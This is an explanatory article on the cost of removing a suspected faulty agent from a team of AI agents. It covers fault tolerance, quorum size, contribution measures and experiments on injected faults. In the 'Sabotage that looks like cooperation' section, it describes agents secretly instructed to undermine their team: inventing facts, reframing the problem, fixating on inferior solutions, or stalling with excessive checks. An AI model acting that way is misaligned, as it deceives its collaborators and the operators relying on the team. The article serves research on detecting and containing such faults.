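# The cost of removing an agent from a working team of AI agents

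## Agent teams, faulty members and the possible responses

A team of AI agents, or multi-agent system, is a group of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages to complete it. Several AI companies offer such teams for programming and research. Any member can misread its instructions, invent a fact, or follow commands that an attacker has hidden in a document, and its messages then spread the mistake to the others. The team's operator can remove a suspected member. This stops any harm the member was causing, but the team also loses its work. If the suspicion was wrong, the team has lost a sound member and kept the faulty one.

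### What a team looks like

An agent here is a language model that has a role, a memory and tools, and acts over several steps. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires a memory that lasts across turns, planning, and the ability to change things through tools or messages. The stricter definition suits a discussion of removal better, because removing a component without memory loses no stored information.

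The model only produces text. Surrounding software carries out its requests to open a file or run a program and returns the results to it. As Weber points out, the prompt defines the agent, and the model could in principle be replaced with another. Two members of a team may therefore run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far.

Most teams have one of three shapes, or a mixture. In a chain, each agent's output is the next agent's input. In a flat group, peers work on the same problem and compare answers. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) uses a version with two rounds of exchange, after which a simple program counts votes. In a team with a coordinator, one agent divides the task, hands the pieces to workers and assembles the results. Weber found that central control was the dominant pattern in 2025, and that the coding agents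 of four major providers share one design, in which a main agent works in a loop and delegates to subagents.

A team's shape determines how much it depends on any one member. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, because the right information could reach its destination by another path, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. But flat teams are harder to coordinate. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) let coding teams of up to five agents organise themselves and observed conflicting changes and heavy message traffic.

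### A coding team of five

Suppose an online shop asks a team of AI agents (a planner, two coders, a tester and a reviewer) to build software that lets its staff issue refunds. After an hour, each agent has information in its context that the others lack.

The planner has read the whole request, including a remark that the shop never gives partial refunds, and it alone has the reasons for how it divided the work. Coder A is writing the payment code. It has discovered by trial and error that the bank's system rejects two refund requests within the same minute, and it has half finished a workaround. Coder B is building the page where staff approve refunds and has found which older pages share its code. The tester has the logs and has learned that one test fails at random, so its failures don't indicate a bug. The reviewer has compared the two coders' changes but has not run either set.

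Now the tester reports that refunds fail. The error appears in coder A's file, but coder A may not have caused it. Coder B may be sending the amount in the wrong format, or the planner may have given the two coders incompatible instructions. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes how, when a planner assigns a wrong subtask, the agents downstream can work from a false premise and enlarge the error as they go. If coder B or the planner is at fault, removing coder A would leave the cause in place, and the team would lose its knowledge of the bank's system.

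### The classical vocabulary

Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, have dealt with unreliable members since the 1970s, and research on agent teams borrows their terms. In a crash fault, the mildest kind, a member stops responding but never sends anything false. In a Byzantine fault, a member may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) lists ordinary software errors as well as malicious attacks as causes of Byzantine faults.

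Consensus is agreement among the sound members on one value. In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order he gave. Both conditions can be met even if the order is foolish, which is a serious gap when the team is agreeing on a piece of code or a diagnosis.

A quorum is the number of members that must agree before a decision counts. If the coding team needs at least two-thirds of its members to approve a release, its quorum is four of its five members. A protocol can offer two guarantees. Safety means that the group never decides anything wrong, and liveness means that it eventually decides something. The journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes these guarantees for a service as users receiving correct replies and eventually receiving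 a reply. A group can keep both guarantees only if few enough of its members are faulty. The classical minimum for tolerating f Byzantine members is 3f + 1 members in total.

### Why honest agents look faulty

Much of this theory assumes deterministic members. In a replicated service, several machines run the same program on the same inputs in the same order, so working copies produce identical outputs. If one copy's output differs from the others, that alone shows the copy is faulty.

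An AI agent that acts differently when given the same task twice isn't necessarily faulty, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) put each of 200 questions to the same agent ten times, using four models from 2024 and 2025. The ten runs took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model, though nobody had attacked or damaged the agents.

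The variation does carry some information about accuracy. Agents were right 82–87% of the time when they took at most two different routes and 41–65% of the time when they took four or more, though harder questions account for part of that gap. In 1,140 runs of six models, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them. Only the differences in tools and order were associated with failure. A monitor for the coding team should therefore ignore an unusual search term from coder A but flag a skipped step that coder A normally performs.

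Agreement between copies of an agent also does not prove that the agent is sound. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it had behaved consistently. It was wrong in the same way each time, so comparing copies would have caught none of these errors.

A group made up entirely of honest agents can look as if it contains a saboteur. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of four to sixteen agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was malicious or had a stake in the result, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Many of the others ran out of time, which is a loss of liveness. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, saw similar failures, including in groups with few enough malicious members for agreement to be achievable. They note that this does not contradict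 the theory, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, not that prompted agents will find it. Both experiments used small open models, and stronger ones would probably do much better at this task. The percentages may not carry over to a modern coding team, but the results show that a stalled discussion is poor evidence of sabotage.

Researchers disagree on how to classify an agent that follows the rules but answers wrongly. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call it Byzantine, like a deliberate attacker, because the other members cannot tell the two apart. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, calls it honest, and so has to assume that honest answers may be poor but are not "overly anomalous" by the standard of some known distribution. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats the mistake as a crash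 fault because it is incorrect but not adversarial. The choice affects team size, because a group needs fewer members to outvote crash faults than Byzantine ones.

The crash-fault reading looks the weakest, because a mistaken member, unlike a crashed one, keeps talking and may persuade the rest. Outvoting mistakes also works only if they are reasonably independent, and Mehta found that taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points because the agents' errors were systematic. Lee and colleagues' definition is safer for designing a protocol but too broad for deciding which agent to remove. They describe the merely mistaken agent as a *temporary* Byzantine agent that may recover after another round of discussion.

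Sometimes the fault lies outside the suspected agent. The faults listed in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) include stale evidence, where an agent reasons from an out-of-date record; poisoned beliefs, which spread from one agent to others; and verifier errors, such as rejecting a safe action. Coder A might be correctly following an outdated plan, or its code might be fine and the test wrong.

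Mieczkowski and colleagues, who argue for comparing agent teams with distributed systems, concede that language models' failures can be "semantic and probabilistic", whereas classical models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failures. This difference occasionally helps the team. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents working on school mathematics problems often withstood more malicious members than the classical limit allows, in some cases six of the seven, plausibly because an agent that can solve the problem itself has little need to trust its peers. A reviewer that cannot check coder A's claim about the bank would benefit less.

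A workable definition of a faulty agent therefore has to be based on results. An agent is faulty if its outputs are wrong or harmful, whether through error, compromise or intent. Every agent is sometimes wrong, so someone still has to decide how much error makes an agent faulty.

### Accusing the wrong agent

A false accusation is one that identifies a sound agent as faulty. It can be a mistake, or a malicious member can cause it deliberately. Precision and recall measure how well an accusation method works. Precision is the share of accused agents that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty agents that the method accuses.

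Mehta's experiment, which flagged unreliable answers rather than agents, shows how far precision and recall can diverge. It treated inconsistent behaviour across repeated runs as a sign of error. For Gemini 3 Pro, 72% of the flagged answers were wrong (precision), and the flags caught 54% of all wrong answers (recall). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, recall was higher at 64%, but precision was only 24%, so about three in four flagged answers were correct. Claude's precision was lower partly because it made fewer errors, which left fewer for the flags to find.

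The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose that 10 agents in 1,000 are faulty, and that a monitor flags nine of them along with 5% of the sound ones. That 5% is about 50 agents, so the monitor's precision is roughly 15%. Removing every flagged agent would mostly remove sound ones, even though the monitor's recall is 90%.

### The responses, from mildest to most severe

Removal is one of several things a team can do about a suspect. If the suspect is coder A, the options are roughly these:

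- Do nothing: the team carries on and relies on the tester and the reviewer to catch bad code.
- Discount: coder A stays, but its output gets little or no weight in the team's decisions.
- Correct: someone repairs coder A's instructions, memory or last output, and it continues.
- Prune: the team cuts coder A's message links while everyone else keeps running.
- Replace: a fresh or trusted agent takes over coder A's position.
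- Remove: coder A can no longer act or reach the others, and its position stays empty.
- Stop the whole team: all five agents halt until someone has found out what happened.

The order is only approximate. Wiping the planner's memory counts as correction, for instance, and could easily do more damage than removing the tester.

Severe responses stop more harm when the suspicion is right, but the team generally loses more from them whether it is right or not. They prevent whatever harm the suspect would have gone on to do, but they don't undo what it has already passed on. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that agents forward and summarise one another's messages and store them in shared memory, so coder A's mistakes may outlast coder A. The team can also lose good work. Kept work measures the share of sound work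 in progress that survives an intervention without anyone having to redo it; the half-finished workaround for the bank survives only if another agent can make sense of it. The team loses redundancy too. Without coder A, no second coder can take over if coder B fails, and if a release still needs four approvals, any one of the four remaining members can block it by not responding.

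## What a faulty agent costs if it stays, and what the team loses if it goes

Removal swaps one loss for another, and comparing the two requires a common baseline. The natural one is how well the team does when every member is sound. Let v be the team's score on a task, such as the percentage of its programs that pass their tests. Two quantities follow:

- Harm = v(sound team) − v(team with the faulty agent still in it)
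- Loss = v(sound team) − v(team without that agent)

Removing the agent changes the score by the harm minus the loss. Suppose the refund team passes 80 of 100 tests when all five agents work properly, 60 when coder A is faulty and 70 when coder A is gone. The harm is 20 and the loss is 10, so removing coder A raises the score by 10. If the other four agents passed only 50 tests without coder A, removing it would lower the score by 10, even though it is faulty.

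Few experiments measure both the harm a faulty agent does if it stays and what the team loses if it goes. Most evidence on harm comes from adding a faulty agent to a team and measuring the drop in the team's score, while most evidence on loss comes from removing a sound agent to see whether the team needed it.

### How much harm one faulty agent does

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison of how different team structures cope with a faulty member. The researchers created faults in two ways. Their AutoTransform method uses a language model to read an agent's instructions, list mistakes the agent could make without the others noticing, and rewrite the instructions so that the agent makes those mistakes while still doing its job. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and, by default, replaces a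 fifth of the lines or sentences in every message it sends with wrong ones.

The experiments used six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each run had one faulty agent, and the others were not told about it. The four tasks were writing short Python programs (the HumanEval benchmark), answering arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

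Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams (chains). In the hierarchical teams, one agent sits above others that communicate with each other. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's conclusion gives different numbers for the hierarchical drop, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

The task mattered about as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6% on code generation, 9.9% on arithmetic, 5.4% on text evaluation and 4.7% on translation. Small errors do more damage in code, where one wrong line can break a program, than in translation, where one clumsy word barely changes the score. The teams had outscored a single agent by only about five points on average, so one faulty member could cancel the benefit of having a team.

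A fault in an agent that gave instructions did somewhat more damage than a fault in one that carried them out. In MetaGPT, a simulated software company, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. That gap is small for a test of 164 problems, but a second system showed the same pattern.

In some settings, the injected errors instead raised the score, by up to 12.1% for a debating team on text evaluation. Huang and colleagues describe cases where an obvious error led another agent to ask for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older bug that had gone unnoticed.

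The harm a faulty agent does depends heavily on whether anyone checks its work. In a three-agent linear coding team, AutoTransform cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge what it receives, and adding an inspector that corrects messages in transit, brought the score back to 75.0. This recovery doesn't seem to carry over to bigger jobs. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) used the same two safeguards on longer programming tasks, building applications with graphical interfaces, and accuracy still fell from 68% to 19% when the agents' instructions were scrambled.

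Later work also complicates the ranking of structures, because flat teams did far better than hierarchies in the 29,000-run experiment described earlier. The results probably disagree because "hierarchical" covers different arrangements. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of their hierarchical teams to a top agent that sees several answers from agents doing the same work. A coordinator that gives each worker a different piece has no second answer to compare. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) supports this reading, since flat teams had a large advantage only when their extra branch already held the information that later agents needed. If the fault occurred before the branch had that information, structure made little difference.

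*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) directly varied how many spare copies of information a team had. Each team had ten workers answering questions that each required two Wikipedia pages. In the faulty runs, one worker always returned an unrelated search result. When every worker could search the whole encyclopedia, the fault did little harm to Magentic-One, a team with a coordinator. It answered 45% of questions exactly right with the fault, against 42.5% in a separate run without it. When each worker could search only half the encyclopedia, the fault lowered the team's score from 25.5% to 6.5%.

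Spare knowledge doesn't help, though, if the team keeps listening to the faulty agent. AgentNet, in which agents pass work along a chain, fell from 67.5% to 1% when all workers had full access, a worse result than with divided access. Laws and Nita-Rotaru think full access made the faulty agent more confident, and so more likely to return a wrong answer.

Better models have not removed the problem. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested current commercial coding agents and found that a strong coordinator's error rate moves towards that of a weaker sub-agent it relies on.

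### Sabotage that looks like cooperation

The faults so far are mostly errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied an agent that sabotages the team on purpose while appearing helpful. They gave one member of each team, chosen at random, one of four sets of secret instructions:

- Suboptimal fixation: keep arguing for a plausible but inferior solution, on grounds such as safety or simplicity.
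- Reframing: steer the discussion towards a related but different problem.
- Fake injection: present invented facts, such as a software library that doesn't exist, as common knowledge.
- Execution delay: say nothing false, but bury the team in detail and calls for more checking.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the centralised team a coordinator planned and wrote the solution, with an expert advising and an evaluator checking. In the decentralised team equal peers discussed the problem and voted. In the layered team an analyst passed work to a solver, who passed it to a validator. Each team answered 100 questions from each of six sets: two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), arithmetic, short biographies and HumanEval. The decentralised team's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

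| Attack | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Biographies | Arithmetic | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 58 | 96 | 70 | 62 | 84 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 73 | 46 | 85 | 68 | 57 | 74 |
| Fake injection | 76 | 51 | 67 | 45 | 48 | 55 |
| Reframing | 79 | 50 | 89 | 61 | 55 | 51 |
| Execution delay | 83 | 57 | 95 | 73 | 62 | 77 |

The damage was worst in programming, where fake injection cut accuracy from 84% to 55% and reframing cut it to 51%. Fake injection corrupts the facts and reframing corrupts the question, both of which the other agents take for granted. Fixation was comparatively effective on multiple-choice exams, where the faulty agent always has a wrong option to defend.

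The other two teams lost less on HumanEval. The centralised team's score fell from 72% to 61% under fake injection and 56% under reframing, and the layered team's fell from 76% to 66% and 62%. Averaged over all six tasks and the three attacks that target accuracy, the decentralised team lost about 13 points, the layered team 11 and the centralised team 8.5. Most of the individual scores are uncertain by four or five points, so small differences mean little. Reframing cut the layered team's GSM8K score from 94% to 69%, although Xie and colleagues describe that team as robust.

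The layered team is essentially a chain, which did worst in Huang and colleagues' study, but here it lost less than the open discussion. Three experiments have now ranked team structures in three different ways. An operator would do better to find out which other agents hold the same information, and which agents check it, than to rely on the team's structure.

Centralised teams probably did well because the coordinator speaks three times and writes the final answer, which limits the harm a saboteur in another role can do. Xie and colleagues warn that a saboteur acting as coordinator could do much more, and their averages combine the two cases.

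The delay attack barely affected accuracy, except possibly on HumanEval in the decentralised team. But it increased the use of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, by between 15% and 83%, depending on the team and the task. If v counted only correct answers, this agent would appear harmless and there would be no reason to remove it, so v has to include running costs too.

To catch such agents, Xie and colleagues built a detector called AgentXposed. A language model rates each agent on six personality traits, including honesty, and tracks changes in the ratings during the conversation. It then questions agents whose ratings have shifted, using methods borrowed from police interrogation. The detector did best against fixation in the layered team, where it caught 78% of the saboteurs, though 16% of the agents it accused were sound. It did worst against delay, the subtlest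 form of sabotage, catching only 56% of the saboteurs in the decentralised team.

### Measuring what an agent contributes

An agent's marginal contribution is v(team) minus v(team without it). For a sound agent in a sound team, this is the loss defined above. A saboteur's contribution may be negative, in which case the team does better without the saboteur.

What the team loses by removing an agent depends on which other agents are present. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that one fixed number per agent cannot describe a team whose members affect each other's work, and defines contribution relative to a particular set of colleagues. Suppose either coder on the refund team could write the payment code alone, and let v be 1 if the code gets written and 0 if not. With both coders present, each has a marginal contribution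 of zero, because the other can write the code. If one is removed, the other's contribution rises to 1. Adding the two zeros would wrongly suggest that the team could do without both.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could have been assembled. For agent i in a team N of n members, it is

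φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every group C of the other members. Each coder in the example gets one half. A five-agent team has 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, and an exact calculation needs a score for each of them.

The plain marginal contribution is more relevant to a decision about removal, because the operator wants to know how removing the agent would affect one particular team. The Shapley value is more useful for judging how much the team would depend on an agent if others also dropped out.

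An agent's solo performance is a poor guide to how much harm it does if it stays or how much the team loses if it goes. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) paired GPT-5 with a much smaller model. GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone, but its Shapley value in the pair was 0.668. With two agents, the Shapley value is the average of an agent's solo score and its marginal contribution, so GPT-5 added only about 0.40 to what its partner scored alone.

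Counting completed tasks can also mislead. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes proposed plans, judged one another's proposals and then assigned the task to one agent. In the version without a shared memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value throughout, even where the system more often chose a smaller agent to do the work. Much of its value came from judging. A monitor that looked only at who produced the output would underrate it, and the refund team's reviewer for the same reason. Adding a shared memory lowered the largest agent's value, which suggests that good records can reduce what a team loses when it removes a strong member.

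Rerunning a task without an agent to measure its contribution also changes the messages the other agents read, and therefore how they respond. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) treats this as a source of bias, which it is if the aim is to credit the agent for past work. If the aim is to predict the effect of removal, the changed responses should be counted, since the remaining agents will read different messages once the agent is gone. In practice, someone must repeat the runs often enough to average out chance, which is hardly possible when the suspected agent is in the middle of a job.

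Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate each agent's contribution from the transcript of a single run by tracing which agents' statements support the final answer. With three agents answering medical questions, their method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents, and it ranked the agents in much the same order. The easiest agents to justify removing are those that contribute little but do great damage when they fail, and Jiang and colleagues found such agents in larger workflows.

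### Four things a team loses

An agent's marginal contribution is a single figure, but it can combine the loss of capacity, a unique role or unique knowledge, redundancy for checking, and a communication path. These losses need different remedies.

Lee, Kim and Woo compared losing agents with keeping damaged ones. On their graphical-interface tasks, MetaGPT normally succeeded 70.5% of the time. Its success rate fell to 22.6% when agents' outputs were scrambled, 21.6% when their instructions were scrambled, and 7.4% when agents stopped at random. All five multi-agent systems they used for comparison did worst on these tasks when agents stopped, but the results for web development were mixed.

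A damaged agent can be worth more than no agent. But the comparison depends on how badly the experimenters chose to damage the agents, and scrambled words are easier to spot than deliberate lies. These agents also crashed without warning, whereas an operator who removes an agent can plan for the gap, which can make a large difference. Laws and Nita-Rotaru found that Magentic-One, AgentNet and a third existing system completed none of their tasks after a worker crashed, while their own system, which reassigns unfinished work, completed all of them.

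Removing an agent damages the part of the work that depended on its role. *Instructional Agents* (2025) describes a team that writes course materials. Removing the lecturer agent made the syllabus and slides worse, while removing the instructional designer made the learning objectives worse. The size of the loss depends on the underlying model. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team that answers questions from public data. The full team gave a more complete answer than the team without its report writer on 63% of queries with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 93% with Llama 3.3.

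Unique knowledge is harder to test for, because these experiments delete an agent before the task starts, when the agent hasn't learned anything yet. Coder A knows about the bank's two-refund limit only because it has been working for an hour. Such experiments therefore probably understate what a team loses when an agent is removed halfway through.

If removing an agent leaves the team without a backup, such as a second coder, the score may not reflect that loss until another agent fails. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams generally withstood disturbances better when they had more agents and more links between them. An operator who judges a removal only by whether the next task succeeds will miss this loss.

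Finally, an agent may be the only route between two others. Removing the middle agent from a chain leaves the last one with no input, and *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients* notes that some pipelines stop working. The value of the team without that agent is then undefined until someone rewires the team. Restoring the path may be easy, since a program could forward the messages, but that program wouldn't replace the missing agent's judgement.

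### When a smaller team does better

Some agents make their team perform worse even though they work as intended. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding them automatically. The method gives every link between agents an adjustable weight and tunes the weights on 40 sample problems. It then drops the agents with the weakest links in each round of discussion. Finally, it tunes the weights again and removes weak links between the remaining agents.

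With Llama 3 8B, a small model, removing agents and links raised average accuracy over six sets of questions from 65.7% for the full team to 68.7%. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.7%. The method also used about a fifth fewer tokens than an earlier technique that removed only links. Picking the agents at random, while still choosing the links carefully, gave 66.7% with the small model, which was still higher than the full team's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues raised the dropout rate to 80%, accuracy was still 66.0%.

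These results come from exam-style questions and short programs that one agent can attempt alone. A single Llama agent scored 64.2%, so the other agents added very little. The refund team could lose much more by removing an agent, because each one handles a different part of the job.

Removing an agent from a team with specialised roles can improve or worsen the team's results. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) simulated seven agents trading large Japanese stocks between September 2023 and November 2025. It scored them by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary. With detailed instructions and a portfolio of 50 stocks, the full team scored 0.90. Removing the agent that studies price movements lowered the score by 0.66. Removing any one of the other four analysts tested raised it by 0.16 to 0.33.

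With vaguer instructions, some of the effects reversed. Removing the price analyst now raised the score by 0.40, and removing the news analyst, which had raised the score before, lowered it by 0.57. One market over two years is weak evidence about investing, but the reversal suggests that contribution scores in general could have the wrong sign once the instructions change. An improvement after removal also doesn't prove that the agent was faulty, because nobody had tampered with any of these analysts.

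Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming "Zombie" Agents* that permanent pruning also discards agents whose problems are only temporary, such as a gap in knowledge that a later message would fill. Their system can instead put an agent on standby and bring it back in a later round. An agent on standby produces nothing new, but a summary of its last answer stays in circulation. The system's average performance was 2.33% better than that of strong competing methods, including permanent pruning. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from bringing agents back.

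### Removing a saboteur or redirecting it

Xie and colleagues also compared removal with a milder response, using the fixation attack on five of their six question sets in all three structures. One defence, called Kick, removes the malicious agent. The other, called Guide, keeps the agent and talks to it as the client over several turns, reminding it of its job and the task.

Kick did best on knowledge and arithmetic questions, gaining around 10 points in several settings, while Guide gained less. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Kick lowered accuracy in all three structures, while Guide raised it by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because Kick leaves the team one agent short, and programming may benefit more than other tasks from having many agents.

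The definitions at the start of this section allow a rough test of that explanation. Fixation had lowered HumanEval accuracy by 10 points in the decentralised team, 5 in the centralised one and 4 in the layered one. If removing the saboteur lowered accuracy further, the loss from removal must have exceeded those amounts. On the two multiple-choice exams, fixation had lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, so a net gain of about 10 points after removal would imply that the loss from removal was only a few points.

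Team size alone could explain the decentralised result only if losing one member lowered a healthy team's HumanEval score from 84% to below 74%. This looks unlikely. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, going from a full discussion team to a single agent lowered the HumanEval score by less than two points with each of two large models, and raised it by four points with the small one. Huang and colleagues did find that objective tasks such as programming gain more from teamwork than subjective ones, which supports the team-size explanation. But most of their coding teams divided the work into roles, so the gain may have come from the roles and not from the number of agents.

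In Xie and colleagues' own experiment on team size, however, HumanEval accuracy in the decentralised team with a reframing saboteur fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. This shows that a larger group can be easier to mislead, but because every team in the experiment contained a saboteur, it doesn't show how a healthy group fares when it shrinks.

Lost roles better explain the decline in the centralised and layered teams. The saboteur's position was random, so Kick would sometimes have removed the only agent instructed to write the code, or the only one instructed to check it. Losing a role matters less on exam questions, because any remaining agent can pick an answer. Guide keeps every role filled. Lost roles don't explain the decline in the decentralised team, whose members were interchangeable. That team may have done worse because it had one fewer agent reading the code, or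 the decline may be partly chance. With 100 problems per test, Guide's gains of 2 to 4 points are also within the margin of error.

How much removal helps also depends on the attack. Fixation was the mildest of the three accuracy attacks on HumanEval, so removal could recover little. Reframing lowered the decentralised team's score by 33 points, so removing that saboteur could take 15 points off the score and still leave the team much better off than keeping it. Xie and colleagues did not test either defence against reframing.

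Two more runs would help to separate the explanations. The first would use a healthy team with one member missing, and the second would use the same smaller team but give the missing member's job to a remaining member. If reassigning the job restored the score, the lost role would explain the drop; otherwise, team size would be the better explanation.

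## How removal changes the number of faults a group can survive

Removing a member from a group that decides by voting affects how well the group tolerates faults, even if that member had no special role or knowledge. Voting protects the group only while sound members outnumber faulty ones by a certain margin, and every removal changes the balance between them. The theory of fault-tolerant systems gives the exact margin, so an operator can calculate which removals make the group safer and which leave it vulnerable to the remaining faulty members.

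### Two minimum sizes

In the simplest arrangement, every member sends its answer to a trustworthy program that counts the votes. Suppose that at most f members are faulty and that the sound ones all give the same answer. At worst, f faulty members all give the same wrong answer. The right answer then needs at least f + 1 votes to win, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 members. The program can accept any answer that gets f + 1 votes, because at least one of those votes must come from a sound member.

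A group without a trusted counter has to be larger. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* deals with replicated services whose machines must agree among themselves on the order of users' requests, over a network that can delay or lose messages. The reasoning behind its minimum of 3f + 1 machines has three steps:

1. Up to f members may never answer, so the group must be able to go ahead after hearing from n − f.
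2. The f members it has not heard from may be sound but slow. All f faulty members could then be among those that answered.
3. That leaves n − 2f answers from sound members, and these must outnumber the f false ones. So n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

With six members, two of them faulty, the group would have to act on four answers, two of which could be false. With seven members, two of them still faulty, it can wait for five answers, at least three of which come from members that are not faulty.

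Similar reasoning determines the size of the quorum, h, which is the number of votes needed to settle a decision. If h is greater than n − f, the faulty members can block every decision by keeping silent. If h is too small, they can vote both ways and help two parts of the group reach different decisions. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) proves how large h must be to prevent such disagreement. If d members vote both ways and everyone else votes once, there are at most n + d votes, while two conflicting decisions need 2h. Disagreement is therefore impossible if 2h > n + d. Another way to see this is that any two quorums share at least 2h − n members. If that overlap is larger than the number of faulty members, it includes at least one sound member, who would not have voted for both decisions.

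For seven members with two faulty, h can be at most 5 and must be more than 4.5, so the quorum is five.

### Removals from a group of seven

A group within these limits does not need to know which members are faulty. A group of seven can agree safely while two faulty members keep voting, and an operator may prefer to leave them in place or limit their influence. For the vote, the benefit of removing a faulty member is that the group can survive more later faults.

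The table shows what happens when an operator removes one or two members from a group of seven that includes two faulty ones.

| Removed | Members left | Faulty members left | Minimum size for that many faults | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| One faulty member | 6 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| One sound member | 6 | 2 | 7 | No |
| Accuser and accused, at least one faulty | 5 | 1 or 0 | 4 or 1 | Yes |
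| Accuser and accused, both sound | 5 | 2 | 7 | No |

After one sound member is removed, no quorum size guarantees both liveness and safety. If the group keeps its quorum of five, the four remaining sound members are too few to reach it alone, so the two faulty members can block every decision. If the group lowers the quorum to four, the faulty members can approve one decision with two of the sound members and a conflicting decision with the other two.

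Neither failure is certain, because the faulty members would have to coordinate, and in the second case the network would also have to keep the two halves apart for long enough. Two agents that are merely confused may never coordinate that way. But the group is no longer guaranteed to avoid either failure, and the operator who removed the wrong member probably doesn't know that.

When one agent accuses another and at least one of them is faulty, removing both keeps the number of faults within what the group can survive, though it may also remove a sound agent. The operator does not have to work out which one is faulty.

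### How many mistakes a group can afford

The same counting works for any number of removals. Suppose a group of n members includes t faulty ones, and the operator removes r faulty members and w sound ones. That leaves n − r − w members, of whom t − r are faulty. The group stays within the Byzantine bound if

n − r − w ≥ 3(t − r) + 1,

which rearranges to

w ≤ n − 3t − 1 + 2r.

The quantity n − 3t − 1 is the number of spare members the group had at the start. Every correct removal adds two to the margin, because the group loses one member but needs three fewer. Every wrongful removal takes one away. For majority voting with a trusted counter, the condition is n − r − w ≥ 2(t − r) + 1, or

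w ≤ n − 2t − 1 + r.

There, a correct removal adds only one to the margin and a wrongful removal still takes one away.

If a group at its minimum size removes r faulty members and w healthy ones, it still meets the Byzantine condition only if w ≤ 2r. At least one in three removed members must therefore be faulty, a precision of one third. For majority voting, the condition is w ≤ r and the required precision is one half.

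A precision of one third is easy to reach in a minimum-size group. Picking a member at random from seven, two of whom are faulty, gives a precision of 2/7, or 29%, so any method of accusation that does slightly better than chance would, on average, leave the group no weaker. In a large group with few faulty members, precision can fall far below a third without doing much damage to the vote. The monitor in the earlier example flagged nine of 10 faulty agents and about 50 of 990 sound ones, a precision of roughly 15%. Removing everyone it flagged would reduce the margin from 969 spare members to about 937. The group's votes would be nearly as secure as before, and the main loss would be the work of about 50 sound agents.

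The order of removals also matters, because the inequality has to hold after each one, not just at the end. Suppose the operator of the seven-member group removes one faulty member and two sound ones, leaving four members, one of them faulty, which is the minimum. Removing the faulty member first raises the margin from zero to two, and the next two removals lower it to one and then zero. If a sound member goes first, the group is immediately outside the bound. If the members vote on removals, the two faulty ones may then be able to influence who goes next.

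A precision of one third is therefore not enough for a minimum-size group that removes members one at a time, since the first removal would break the bound two times out of three. The operator can act on the strongest accusation first, or wait and make several removals at once. A spare member also helps. A group of eight with two faulty members can survive one wrongful removal before making any correct ones.

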